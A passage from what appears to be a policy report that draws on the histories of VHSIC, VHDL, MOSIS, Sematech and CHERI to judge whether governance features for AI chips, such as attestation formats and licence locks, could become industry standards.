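| 2 | Late 1984 | Honeywell, IBM, TRW | Build 0.5-micron chips on a pilot production line |
| 3 | 1980, alongside the others | About 50 organisations at first | Support the rest with design tools, packaging, production equipment and so on |

Besides setting size and speed requirements, the specification required chips to work from −55°C to +85°C, survive radiation and test themselves. Each contractor also had to plan how other defence companies could buy its chips.

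The Pentagon spent $10.5 million on the planning contracts, $167 million on the first Phase 1 contracts and about $918 million in all. That total excludes most of the spending on a related manufacturing programme, which came from other budgets. This may be why *DoD Silicon Investment Strategy* (1992), by the Pentagon's Advisory Group on Electron Devices, calls VHSIC a billion-dollar programme.

### From test boards to weapons

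The contractors produced 29 first-generation chip designs and nine second-generation ones. TRW had the first working chip in February 1983, 21 months after the contracts began. By the end of 1987, total production had passed 100,000 chips. The share of chips that worked ranged from under 10%, which is barely worth producing, to over 70%, depending on the design.

The second generation came closer to its size target than to its speed target. IBM finished first, in December 1988, with a sonar demonstration that ran at 50 megahertz. It adapted a 1.0-micron process it was developing for commercial chips, shrinking only one part of each transistor, the gate, to 0.5 microns. TRW's "superchip" had over four million transistors, more than half of them spares to replace faulty ones. It ran at 12 megahertz in its December 1989 demonstration. Honeywell was due to demonstrate its chips in September 1990,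 the month the programme ended.

To get the chips into weapons, VHSIC shared the cost of about 27 "technology insertion" projects with the offices in charge of radars, torpedoes, aircraft and other systems. One of the best results was a new version of the Navy's AN/AYK-14 airborne computer. It needed five chips instead of 13, and engineers took 30 months to go from design to test board, compared with 42 for the previous version.

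Congress's auditors, however, found that contractors had significant delays with the first generation, and advised the Pentagon not to approve another $62.2 million for insertion subsidies (GAO, 1985). The Pentagon disagreed, and Congress chose to spend more. When the programme closed, its final report gave two examples of weapons electronics that used VHSIC technology and had a production date: the Navy computer and a radar processor for the F-16 fighter. More than 40 other military projects were still in development.

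### Which demands reached commercial products

The VHSIC chips themselves were hardly used in commercial products. The VHSIC Program Office describes one commercial application in detail, a desktop supercomputer called QUEN. Engineers at Johns Hopkins University built a prototype with memory chips that TRW had made for VHSIC and arithmetic chips that Raytheon had developed with VHSIC features. The company that turned it into a product used ordinary commercial chips for the arithmetic and kept VHSIC technology for the circuits that connected them.

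Radiation hardening spread even less, although it became cheap. IBM added it to the standard process for all its military chips with no appreciable increase in cost. The only commercial use IBM's managers mentioned was in space. In 1992 the Advisory Group on Electron Devices still listed radiation hardening among the few needs that justified separate military work. Radiation hardening is probably the closest precedent in VHSIC for tamper resistance, because both protect a chip against conditions most customers never expect to face.

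Built-in self-test did better. Contractors typically linked the chip's internal storage elements into a chain. In test mode, the chip loads a pattern of ones and zeros into the chain, runs its logic and checks the result. A generator on the chip can supply the patterns, so the test needs little outside equipment. The second-generation specification required chips to detect more than 95% of "stuck-at" faults, in which a connection is permanently at zero or one. IBM's self-test alone found 55% to 90% of these faults, depending on the chip, but adding a test of the connections at the chip's edge raised this to over 97%.

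By 1990 many commercial chips used these methods, and several sellers of custom chips included the necessary circuits in their standard design libraries. The office credits VHSIC with starting the trend. The programme may well have sped it up, but manufacturers had their own reasons to find faulty chips before customers did, so they might have adopted self-test anyway.

The Phase 2 contracts required Honeywell, IBM and TRW to agree on interface standards that would let chips from different companies work together. The companies produced four documents that anyone could use. One covered electrical signals, and the other three covered buses, which are shared sets of wires over which chips or circuit boards exchange data. The first bus carried data between boards. The other two carried test commands, one between boards and the other between chips.

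The data bus went mainly into military aircraft. An industry group called JTAG was preparing its own standard for the chip-level test bus through the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. The Pentagon's design and JTAG's influenced each other and became similar. By 1990 the VHSIC Program Office expected the industry's version to replace the Pentagon's, even in military equipment. The Pentagon got much of the function it wanted, but through a standard it didn't control.

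Designing a chip cost $100 to $200 per gate in 1980, or at least $2 million for 20,000 gates, and only IBM among the six Phase 1 contractors had adequate design software. The contractors wrote new design tools, but hardly anyone else used them because most worked only alongside each company's private software, and users wanted commercial products with proper support. The Pentagon then planned a complete design system, but dropped the plan because it would have cost too much and commercial software was improving quickly. A few narrower tools became products. Larry Sumney, VHSIC's first director, wrote that the cost of some designs had fallen below $1 per gate by 1990, and credited the programme with a significant part of the improvement but by no means all of it.

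### How VHDL went from a contract to a standard

After abandoning the complete design system, the Pentagon focused on a common hardware description language. Engineers use this kind of language, which is similar to a programming language, to describe what a circuit does and how its parts connect. Software can then simulate the circuit before anyone makes it.

The Pentagon wanted such a language mainly for spare parts. Its weapons took seven to ten years to develop, while a chip factory's process lasted about two, so a part could go out of production before the weapon entered service. With a complete description that did not depend on any one process, another company could make a replacement years later. The VHSIC Hardware Description Language, or VHDL, developed in the following steps:

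1. In 1979 and 1980 officials surveyed existing languages and found them too limited or the private property of one company.
2. In summer 1981 experts from industry, universities and government met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to decide what a common language should do.
3. In July 1983 the Pentagon hired the software company Intermetrics, with IBM and Texas Instruments, to develop the language and a simulator.
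4. In January 1984 it released information about VHDL from arms-export rules.
5. In August 1985 Intermetrics released version 7.2. Another contractor organised tests by outside users, whose comments went into the next version.
6. In December 1985 the programme submitted the language to the IEEE, which set up a group to revise it.
7. In December 1987 the IEEE approved it as Standard 1076.
8. In September 1988 the Pentagon began to require VHDL descriptions of new custom digital chips made for it.

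So the IEEE, an independent body, already owned the language when the Pentagon required suppliers to use it. Commercial users had also shaped it. A commercial division of IBM built a design system on version 7.2 before the IEEE had approved a standard, and its experience led to many of the revisions.

In an essay for the VHSIC Program Office, Randolph Harr, who chaired the VHDL users' group, describes how VHDL spread among companies that sell design software. Start-ups adopted it first because they didn't have to invent their own language and could sell to more customers. Makers of synthesis software, which turns a description into a circuit, switched very quickly because they had struggled to support a different language for each customer. The large established companies held back because they had invested heavily in their own languages. Then the market leader, Mentor Graphics, announced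 full support. Nine months later, at the industry's 1989 trade show, every major company was demonstrating or promoting VHDL.

The VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1988), an annual report, describes 21 efforts to develop tools for the chip-design language VHDL. Two years later, about 50 suppliers had products on sale or in development, and an estimated 1,000 sites could use the language. Engineers still use VHDL and its rival, Verilog, to design chips.

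It's hard to separate the effect of the Pentagon's rule from the appeal of VHDL itself. The rule probably mattered most to companies that made custom military chips. In a survey of 29 of them, only two offered VHDL simulation, but 23 planned to within a year. Synthesis companies had good reasons to switch to VHDL even without the rule. Some other common language might have emerged without VHSIC, though the surveys of 1979 and 1980 found no obvious candidate.

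VHDL also outlasted its funding, unlike much of the Pentagon's other work on silicon. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices complained that VHSIC had absorbed nearly all of the Pentagon's money for silicon research, and that most support ended with the programme. By then the IEEE and the software companies were maintaining VHDL. But VHDL changed how engineers describe chips, not what the chips do, so it only partly supports the second premise.

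### Why the language spread further than the chips

One common explanation is that the Pentagon had become too small a customer. The earliest and latest figures come from American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*.

| Period | Government purchases of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First four years of integrated circuits, around 1960 | Nearly all, by the Pentagon and NASA | American Affairs |
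| 1960s | Over 70% of the US market, by the Pentagon | VHSIC Program Office |
| Late 1970s | Under 10%; one estimate for the military is 7% | VHSIC Program Office |
| Early 1990s | About $3 billion a year, against US output of over $30 billion | Advisory Group on Electron Devices |
| Mid-2020s | Under 1%, by the Pentagon | American Affairs |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The early 1990s figure includes chips inside workstations, telephone switches and other finished products, so it doesn't show that the military share recovered. The overall decline is clear, though, and helps explain why companies didn't redesign their ordinary products to suit the military. But the Pentagon was an equally small customer when it promoted VHDL, so market share can't explain why the language did so much better than the chips.

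Slow procurement also kept VHSIC chips from building a large military market. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices estimated that a technology took 10 to 15 years to go from demonstration to use in the field. New generations of memory chips came out every three years, so a weapon could enter service with parts four generations old. Slow procurement is a weaker explanation for the chips' absence from commercial products, whose makers didn't have to wait for the Pentagon.

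Export restrictions may have discouraged those makers. Congress put VHSIC technology under arms-export rules from the start, whereas general-purpose chips, even those built to military standards, normally came under lighter commercial controls. The rule published in December 1984 covered military signal-processing chips above 10¹¹ gate-hertz per cm². This was one fifth of the first-generation target, so any military signal-processing chip that met the target was covered. Some Pentagon officials wanted to classify the whole programme. Their colleagues in research objected that this would raise costs and make the technology harder to share, and the dispute lasted for years. A 1986 instruction required companies to protect unclassified VHSIC information almost as if it were classified, but few contracts ever applied it.

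The timing fits this explanation quite well. The Pentagon freed VHDL from the arms-export rules seven months before Intermetrics began writing the software, but the VHSIC office supported treating the chips like any others in commercial use only near the end of the programme. However, officials may have released VHDL early because they already hoped to make it a standard. Early release also wasn't enough by itself, since data on the bus interface chip came out in August 1985 and the data bus still remained mostly military.

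Commercial progress was a bigger problem for the chips. According to the VHSIC Program Office, both generations reached the prototype stage before comparable commercial chips. But by 1988 the 1.25-micron technology was becoming standard for advanced chips, so the lead was mostly gone before most of the weapons were ready. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices concluded that special defence chips could not match the best commercial ones on quality, reliability, performance and cost. A VHDL description stays useful longer than a chip because engineers can reuse it when the manufacturing process changes.

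Ease of adoption is probably the main reason VHDL influenced industry standards more than the VHSIC chips did. To use a VHSIC chip, a company had to design a product around it and depend on a military supplier. A software company could start with part of VHDL, as Viewlogic did, and add the rest when customers asked for it. The interface standards fell between the two in both ease of adoption and influence. They were free documents, like VHDL, but a company had to add circuits to its chips to follow them. These are only a handful of cases from one programme, and commercial engineers also had more use for the items that were easier to adopt, so ease of adoption and commercial demand may both have been necessary.

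### The companies that raced to meet the targets

VHSIC's defenders argue that it had its greatest effect on companies it didn't pay. The programme's director, John MacCallum, wrote in the annual report for 1988 that outside companies took great pride in announcing that they had met or beaten its targets. Raytheon and Harris signed unpaid contracts so they could exchange information with the programme. The paid contractors invested an estimated two or more times what they received. Honeywell spent about $300 million of its own money, nearly three times the value of its contracts. Leonard Weisberg, who started VHSIC at the Pentagon and later became a vice president at Honeywell, estimated that the programme had brought advanced military chips forward by three to five years.

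Blessing (2025), in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, finds that VHSIC produced no major technical advances but encouraged American chipmakers to do more long-term research and to specialise.

Some early assessments were also favourable. The Defense Science Board's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) Program*, from a task force led by the former Pentagon research chief William Perry, recommended VHSIC as a model for other defence technologies. Fong (1986), in *The potential for industrial policy*, drew wider lessons from how VHSIC used competition between companies and reduced threats to their proprietary interests. By 1987, however, Perry was disappointed that the programme had only partly brought commercial chipmakers and weapons contractors together. Sumney disagreed and thought VHSIC had taught rival American companies to work in teams.

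Much of the praise comes from people who ran VHSIC or worked for its contractors. MacCallum was also executive director of the advisory group that credited VHSIC in 1992 with speeding up the commercial industry. Still, the contractors' investments suggest that the effect was real. But according to the final report, the targets were within reach of what leading companies were already developing. These companies all wanted smaller and faster chips, and VHSIC gave them a deadline and a numerical target. They seem unlikely to compete in the same way over governance features, such as a chip that stops working when its licence expires.

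### DARPA's VLSI Project and MOSIS

While VHSIC specified chips, DARPA's Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) Project paid to make chips easier to design. Its funding was nearly $100 million a year by 1982, according to American Affairs, similar to VHSIC's average of about $92 million a year ($918 million over the decade). The project mostly funded research communities rather than chips for particular weapons. One result, according to DARPA's *Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI)*, was a simpler kind of processor called RISC, which was later used in supercomputers and mobile devices.

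The project also led to MOSIS, the shared manufacturing service that helped separate chip design from manufacture. Kuan and West trace the service to two changes. Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox wrote design rules in proportions instead of microns, so a design would still work when factories moved to smaller features. Caltech researchers also created an open file format, because the company behind the leading format refused to share it. In a 1979 trial, students and researchers at 11 universities sent in 124 designs and had working chips on their way back 29 days later.

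MOSIS at first accepted designs only in the open format. It put several projects on each silicon wafer to split the cost among them, and bought spare capacity from existing manufacturers.

Established American companies had little interest in making other people's chips as their main business. Mead found more interest in Taiwan, which he visited in the winter of 1981–82. Morris Chang founded TSMC there in 1987, partly with government money, and later credited Mead's ideas as the basis of the company.

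VHDL and MOSIS both spread by giving newcomers something useful that they could try cheaply, while established companies had their own systems to protect. VHSIC's chip contracts went mostly to large companies with secure military business, which had less reason to change what they sold to everyone else.

### An attestation format and an on-chip lock

An attestation format would resemble VHDL more than a VHSIC chip. It would define how a chip sets out its signed report, so that the same software could check chips from Nvidia, Google and others. If a chip already produces such a report, its maker could adopt the format through firmware or provide software to translate the report. A public programme could follow VHDL's path by paying for a first version and free test software, letting outside users try it, and handing it to an independent standards body before requiring it in government purchases.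 Governments buy too few AI chips for that requirement to achieve much alone, but a cloud company with machines from several makers would have its own reasons to prefer a single format.

The comparison is weaker on security, because nobody had much to gain from faking a VHDL description, whereas a smuggler could gain a lot from a false attestation. A common format wouldn't protect the chip's private key, and stronger protection would need new silicon. This creates a tension between the first two premises, since tamper resistance is where public research would help most, but it is also the kind of feature, like radiation hardening, that VHSIC failed to spread.

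An on-chip lock, such as Petrie's blocks that stop working without a licence, would be even harder to spread. The designer would have to fit it into each new generation, and the customer would be paying for a function that only restricts the chip. A government contract could well produce a working chip with such a lock. Judging by VHSIC, the company would keep selling everyone else a chip without one, unless the law or its largest customers required the lock.

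## How Sematech let rival companies choose the shared research

The Pentagon set the targets for VHSIC's contractors, whereas Sematech let rival chipmakers choose the research together while the government paid up to half the cost. Sematech is therefore a good test of the third premise, that a consortium will pursue an aim its members do not share.

### Fourteen rivals and a matching grant

Japan overtook the United States in chip production in 1985. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, told a symposium that Japanese factories finished about 98% of the wafers they started (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips), compared with 80% to 90% in American factories. He said Japanese factories also made two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment (National Research Council, *The U.S. Experience*, 2003).

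In August 1987 a group of American chip and computer companies founded Sematech, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", which was based in Austin, Texas. Its 14 original members, including IBM, Intel, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments, had about 80% of US chipmaking capacity. That December Congress authorised the Pentagon to help fund it. The government planned to contribute $100 million a year for five years, and the members would at least match that. Federal funding continued for longer than planned and totalled about $850 million. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced the symposium session, thought Sematech would probably not have formed without the government, whose involvement made companies feel they couldn't risk being left out.

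Each member paid Sematech 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. Irwin and Klenow point out in *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996) that the maximum favoured the largest companies, since chip sales above $1.5 billion added nothing to what they owed. But every member had one vote on the board, whatever it paid. Members also lent engineers to Sematech, typically for two years, and in 1991 these engineers made up nearly 60% of its technical staff.

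The government had much less say. Under the United States Code's *Semiconductor Research* (2015), all the members had to agree on Sematech's charter, while the Secretary of Defense only had to be consulted on its annual plan. Public money could cover no more than half the research costs. DARPA oversaw the grant from April 1988 and attended board meetings, but it wasn't a member. According to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors, Congress deliberately limited the Pentagon's power to change the research programme.

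DARPA had more influence before it paid. In May 1988, worried that the members' plan was inadequate, it agreed to fund Sematech only if the consortium promised to write a detailed operating plan and spend at least 20% of its budget on research outside its own facilities.

### Why chip design stayed outside

Sematech didn't design chips, and its by-laws barred it from selling them. The law described its purpose as research on manufacturing. The members sold competing products, so they probably wanted to share their designs least of all. They shared what they called "precompetitive" information about processes and equipment, and each then fitted the results into its own secret production process. Sematech didn't limit members' own research.

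Several rules made this sharing safer. A 1984 law had given research consortia a partial exemption from antitrust rules. Under the Sematech law, the public could not use freedom-of-information requests to get confidential information that the Pentagon obtained, and Pentagon staff could not disclose members' trade secrets. The Pentagon could use Sematech's technology and pass it to defence contractors for military work, but could not transfer it to anyone for commercial use. The law also put exports of Sematech's technology under ordinary commercial controls rather than the arms-export rules that had covered VHSIC chips.

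At first, Sematech licensed its knowledge only to members for two years, and its suppliers could sell newly developed equipment only to members for one year. Once members started talking, many found that they had been keeping similar secrets and struggling with similar problems.

Most governance features would fall outside the kind of research that Sematech's members agreed to share. A root of trust is part of a chip's architecture, which the members of an AI chip consortium would presumably guard as closely as Sematech's members did. Methods for testing tamper resistance would fit better, as would an enclosure that several companies could buy from the same supplier. Sematech might still have declined to fund an enclosure, since in 1989 it dropped the testing, assembly and packaging of finished products to free money for other work.

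### From a model factory to the equipment makers

In 1987, executives from several member companies and their suppliers drew up Sematech's first plan, which centred on a factory of its own. They intended to spend more than 80% of the budget inside Sematech. A production line would make memory chips with technology from IBM and AT&T to demonstrate advanced manufacturing methods.

Progress was slow. Moore recalled that some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. Sematech also found that it could do little to improve manufacturing unless it ran a factory at full volume.

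In early 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, and the rest from Japan. Sematech concluded that the American equipment industry would not survive this loss of sales. The members changed the programme, and in February 1990 the board adopted eight objectives, including having at least one viable American supplier of each important type of equipment.

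Sematech soon shifted its spending toward equipment makers. Irwin and Klenow cite a press report that spending on projects with them rose from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years, out of a 1991 budget of $233 million. GAO puts the share somewhat lower, reporting that about 48% of the 1991 budget went to outside research, mostly through supplier contracts. By then Sematech was using only about 60% of its own factory's capacity.

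The largest project was in lithography, which prints a circuit pattern onto a wafer. Japanese companies had more than 80% of the world market for steppers, the machines that do this. Sematech spent $145 million on lithography between 1988 and 1992, mostly with two American suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) reports that both companies brought out machines that closed the technical gap, though it gives only a few examples of members buying them. The change was more visible in other purchases. Motorola originally expected to equip a new factory mostly with foreign machines, but almost 80% of the machines it used were American.

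DARPA had pressed for more outside research a year before the study, so the government and the members both favored it. But the large shift came only after the members looked at their own purchasing plans. They also had a commercial reason to want the shift, since a chipmaker that depends on its rivals' suppliers would like an alternative. GAO's main criticism was that Sematech should have assessed the equipment makers' condition at the start, which would have moved money to them sooner.

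### What the evaluations found

For its July 1992 report, GAO sent written questions to Sematech, DARPA and the 14 original members, and all but one member replied. Sematech was on schedule to show by the end of 1992 that it could make chips with 0.35-micron features using only American equipment. This would bring the United States level with Japan in equipment, although the original aim had been to regain the lead in manufacturing. The average share of working chips on an American wafer rose from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991. In Japan it rose from 75% to 93%, so the gap narrowed from 15 percentage points to nine.

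Six members told GAO that they had at least broken even on their contributions. AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had done so for the first time in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic said they had received less than they expected, and the remaining three members gave no overall answer.

For the September review, GAO also interviewed 26 suppliers, 19 engineers who had returned from Austin, and ten chipmakers outside the consortium. Twenty-three of the suppliers said their relations with the members had improved. The outside chipmakers had generally gained little, but five of the ten thought Sematech was making the American industry at least moderately more competitive. Because they had no stake in the consortium, their view is perhaps better evidence than the members' satisfaction. Still, GAO could not determine how much of the industry's improvement was due to Sematech.

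Irwin and Klenow tried to measure one effect by comparing members with other companies. They used accounts from 71 American companies between 1970 and 1993, including six of the original members. Their model predicted a company's research spending, as a share of sales, from its spending the year before, its age, its usual level and the conditions in the industry that year. Membership appeared to lower research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales. Applying a middle value of 1.4% to the $20.7 billion that members in the sample sold in 1991 gives:

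0.014 × $20.7 billion ≈ $290 million a year

Irwin and Klenow round this to $300 million and interpret it as a saving. If 14 companies would each have spent $1 million on the same project, doing it once saves $13 million without any loss of knowledge. They argue that companies have every reason to pay for such shared research themselves, so the saving would not justify a subsidy.

Flamm and Wang (2003) re-examined the data in *SEMATECH Revisited* and found serious problems. Irwin and Klenow had swapped their results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets. One estimate, published as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been about 0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. A version that gave larger companies more weight still showed a fall of about 1.5 points. But when Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the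 data to 1998, the margins of error became very large, and the results depended on the choice of companies, years and method. They conclude, with reservations, that members probably reduced their research spending somewhat.

Flamm and Wang also dispute what such a fall in research spending would mean. Suppose two companies each need the same three preliminary projects before they can develop their own products. Sharing the projects halves each company's cost, which could make both products worth developing, and total research spending might rise. So the change in spending is not enough to judge whether Sematech deserved public money. Flamm and Wang are sure only that many members found it worthwhile, because those members kept paying after the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before.

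Sematech's contribution to the recovery of the American chip industry is even harder to judge. Moore thought it had played a part, along with many other factors. Irwin and Klenow suspect that most of the recovery came from a cheaper dollar, a trade agreement that limited Japanese competition, and the declining importance of memory chips compared with microprocessors. AT&T warned GAO that American companies typically held their market share in recessions and lost it afterwards.

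Savings on duplicated research are weak evidence of steering, because the companies would have done the work anyway. The equipment programme is stronger evidence, because Motorola and Intel both reported buying American machines instead of foreign ones, although the companies had chosen that aim themselves.

### Roadmaps and shared standards

Sematech also helped rivals agree on what to build next and when. A technology roadmap sets out what chips, processes and equipment need to achieve by certain dates. No company has to follow it, but an equipment maker that ignores it may finish a machine before its customers want one, or after they have bought another. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, designed the roadmaps, and Moore credited Sematech with a leading role in pursuing them.

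The government took part in this planning but did not control it. In 1993 Congress created a Semiconductor Technology Council to advise on research and help update the national roadmap. Six of its 16 seats went to officials, nine to people from companies that made chips, used them or supplied chipmakers, and one to an academic.

The move to wafers 300 mm across shows why companies wanted a common timetable. Equipment makers could not afford to develop separate generations of machines for 200 mm and 300 mm wafers, so Moore said that the industry had to change in "lock step". But some suppliers complained that Sematech had encouraged the change too early, and that they had invested in 300 mm equipment before chipmakers were ready to use it. A roadmap provides no way to compensate companies that follow its dates when their customers don't.

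Shared standards worked in a similar way. Sematech published a model for calculating the full cost of owning a machine, including running costs and spoiled wafers. At least eight members adopted the model, and more than 100 suppliers asked for the software. Several chipmakers had also asked Silicon Valley Group for custom changes to one machine, and the company was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once. A Sematech team ranked the subsystems, and the top ten became the standard version, which cut nine months from development.

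Factory software is the most useful example for governance features. Different machines used incompatible connections, and one member told GAO that no chipmaker bought enough equipment to make suppliers agree on a standard. Sematech chose a common platform based on Unix, and suppliers began to convert their products. A group of AI chip companies and their largest customers could promote a common attestation format in the same way. They would find it much harder to agree on a date for introducing usage limits, because a roadmap coordinates companies that already share a goal.

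### The campaign for a cleaner chip

Sematech's environmental research was its nearest parallel to a governance feature. The demand for it came from outside the industry, and it would mainly benefit workers and people living near chip factories, not the members' customers.

Chipmakers used toxic gases such as arsine and phosphine, and solvents that had harmed workers' reproductive health. The Campaign for Responsible Technology, a coalition of community, labour and environmental groups, wanted Congress to make the environment an explicit goal for Sematech, with its own budget line. The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip* described the campaign in January 1992. Lenny Siegel, one of the environmentalists, thought the industry's structure made it difficult to prevent pollution, but he did not think the industry opposed doing so.

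Sematech had already done some work of this kind. It had demonstrated a way to reprocess acids that reduced waste and made the chemicals purer, and had replaced some arsine gas with solid arsenic. A spokesman said Sematech was already doing a great deal and had not decided whether to adopt the campaign's proposal.

Sematech was less forthcoming with information. After a meeting in August 1991, the campaigners asked which dangerous substances it used and how it planned to eliminate them, but Sematech did not reply. In September, it broke off the discussions after a local organiser criticised it in the press. In November, it said it was open to talks again, the same day the campaigners published letters to two members of Congress about their concerns. By January, it had still not provided a list of the substances.

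The campaigners admitted that they had little influence in Congress. But Sematech's first five years of federal funding were about to end, and LSI Logic had just announced that it was leaving, so the campaigners' support might have helped in a close fight over renewal.

Congress made environmental and safety research a condition of the grant in the early 1990s, but the amount and the terms are hard to establish. GAO's breakdown of Sematech's research from 1988 to 1992 has no environmental category. It lists $12.8 million of outside research on "contamination-free manufacturing", but this meant keeping particles off the wafers. The sections on Sematech in the United States Code don't contain an environmental requirement either. Congress may have put the condition in an annual spending law, in which case the condition would have had to be renewed each year.

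Some of the later work is easier to trace. In 1996 the University of Arizona began hosting a research centre on less polluting ways to make chips, with partners at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. The National Science Foundation and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry body that funds university research, each promised $1 million a year for five years, according to NSF (1996). Sematech contributed $750,000 to start it, about 7% of the centre's planned funding and less than 0.4% of what Sematech had been spending in a typical year.

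A later branch of Sematech opened an environment, safety and health centre in Austin. Silicon Semiconductor's *Sematech tackles green issues* lists the centre's intended benefits as lower energy consumption, lower costs and greater productivity. Chipmakers would want these benefits even if they had no interest in the environment.

These projects show that Sematech did environmental research, but not that Congress's condition made factories cleaner. Chip companies made a more definite commitment to reduce pollution through their trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which signed a voluntary agreement on emissions with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA's *Memorandum of Understanding*). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Semiconductor Manufacturers to Limit Emission of Potent Greenhouse Gas* (2001) lists 21 companies that joined this effort to reduce perfluorocompounds,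 a group of greenhouse gases that chip factories release. They included Hyundai and NEC, which were not among Sematech's founders. Sematech's research may have made the reductions easier.

Sematech had begun its acid and arsenic projects before Congress acted, and the acid project helped production as well as the environment, so it can't be shown that Congress's condition was needed for this work. Sematech was willing to work on cleaner processes while it avoided questions about its own chemicals, leaving the request for a list of substances unanswered. That is a small piece of evidence from one dispute, but it is closely relevant to governance features because attestation and location checks also give outsiders information about what a company is doing.

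### The companies that left

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving Sematech, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that Sematech had stopped developing processes for more advanced chips and was instead giving cash to equipment companies. LSI Logic and Harris told GAO that they had been more interested in the original plan to raise yields and cut costs through better manufacturing methods.

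These companies left over a decision by the other members, not a government demand. Their departure still shows how little a consortium can impose, since any member could leave with two years' notice. Sematech could survive losing three companies because most of the largest chipmakers stayed. An AI chip consortium would be more fragile. If Nvidia left over a usage limit, the remaining members would supply well under half of the world's new AI computing power, and Nvidia could keep selling chips without the limit.

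Other companies never joined. Most of the ten outside chipmakers that GAO interviewed said they were too small to afford the minimum dues, and Sematech also required new members to pay for the years they had missed. Moore listed the lack of new American members among Sematech's disappointments, because the number of American chip companies had grown quickly.

Sematech also excluded foreign-owned companies at first. In 1988 it turned away a Japanese applicant, which Irwin and Klenow identify as Hitachi's American subsidiary and Flamm and Wang identify as NEC. Foreign chipmakers began joining some projects in the mid-1990s, and in 1999 the consortium became International Sematech. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a critic who saw the focus on rescuing American companies as Sematech's fundamental problem. The 2022 CHIPS Act, which provided for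 a National Semiconductor Technology Center modelled partly on Sematech, allowed for work with companies from allied countries.

### Where the government wanted something different

For most of Sematech's existence, the Pentagon could meet its goals by helping the members meet theirs. DARPA saw a strong commercial chip industry as its main return on the grant. The members supplied about 70% of the semiconductors in military systems, so better factories helped the Pentagon even if nobody designed them with weapons in mind.

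DARPA and the American chipmakers differed more about the next stage. DARPA wanted factories that could make small batches of many different chips cheaply and quickly, which suits weapons. The chipmakers had built theirs to make large volumes of a few products. Both expected computer-controlled factories to cut costs, and Sematech did take up research on flexible manufacturing. But DARPA did not rely on the members to pursue the rest of its agenda. In 1992 it proposed to stop reserving money for Sematech after one more year and to award $80 million a year to the projects that best met the Pentagon's needs, at Sematech or elsewhere.

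Sematech's officials objected that this would shift their work from technology companies could use in two or three years to research that might take ten years longer to apply. Ten of the 12 remaining members were also unwilling to pay more if federal support fell. Congress renewed the funding in 1993, and the next year Sematech announced that it would give up the subsidy.

Sematech's members readily took up public aims that also solved a problem of their own, such as keeping American equipment makers in business or agreeing on standards. They accepted some environmental work, at least where it cost little or saved money. They were much less interested in telling outsiders about their operations or in research that only the military would use. The third premise is therefore mostly false as stated, although members may tolerate a little work on an aim they don't share.

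An AI chip consortium might well develop tests for tamper-proof enclosures, which cloud companies and their customers could use, but it would be poorly suited to developing usage limits. A government that insisted on usage limits would have the most leverage before its first payment, as DARPA did in 1988, because it could still write the feature and a deadline into the grant. But today's AI chip designers are rich enough to turn the money down.

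## Four security features, and why some became standard

The fourth premise is that companies will build in a governance feature once it works, and that they and their customers will leave it on. Neither VHSIC nor Sematech produced anything very close to attestation, so four other security features are a better test. CHERI protects a program's memory. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores keys and supports attestation. The Clipper chip encrypted phone calls but left a way in for the police, and Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust.

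### CHERI and the Morello board

Programs find their data with pointers, which are numbers that give a location in memory. In older languages such as C and C++, a faulty program can follow a pointer past the end of the data it should be reading, or keep using memory it has already given up. Attackers exploit such mistakes to steal secrets or take control. Microsoft and Google trace about 70% of their reliability and security problems to them, according to Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*

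CHERI, short for Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions, replaces each 64-bit pointer with a 128-bit "capability" that contains the address, the limits of the memory the program may use, and what the program may do there. The processor blocks any access outside those limits. A program can narrow a capability but never widen it. If a program overwrites one with ordinary data, the processor clears an extra validity bit and the capability stops working.

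DARPA has supported this work at the University of Cambridge since 2010, and the chip designer Arm joined in 2014. In 2019 the British government started a £70 million programme, Digital Security by Design, to bring CHERI to market. The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM wrote for UKRI, Britain's public research funder, explains why companies had not brought it to market themselves. Chipmakers wouldn't build hardware that had no software, programmers wouldn't write software for hardware that didn't exist, and customers weren't asking for either.

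UKRI counts £238 million of private investment, twice the £117 million it expected. About £102 million was extra spending on the funded work, mostly by Arm, and companies had pledged another £4.4 million when they accepted grants. The remaining £132 million, mostly from large companies such as Google and Microsoft, went to related research outside the funded projects. It's hard to tell how much of that research the programme caused. Without the outside research, the total would be about £106 million, a little less than UKRI expected.

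Most of Arm's money went into Morello, a demonstrator powerful enough to stand in for a phone or server processor. Morello worked, and 51 businesses tried it or a smaller CHERI board through an access scheme. The programme's target was favourable evaluations from 200 companies. UKRI cites a survey in which 80% of respondents liked Morello for future products, but only 14 people answered, six of them from businesses.

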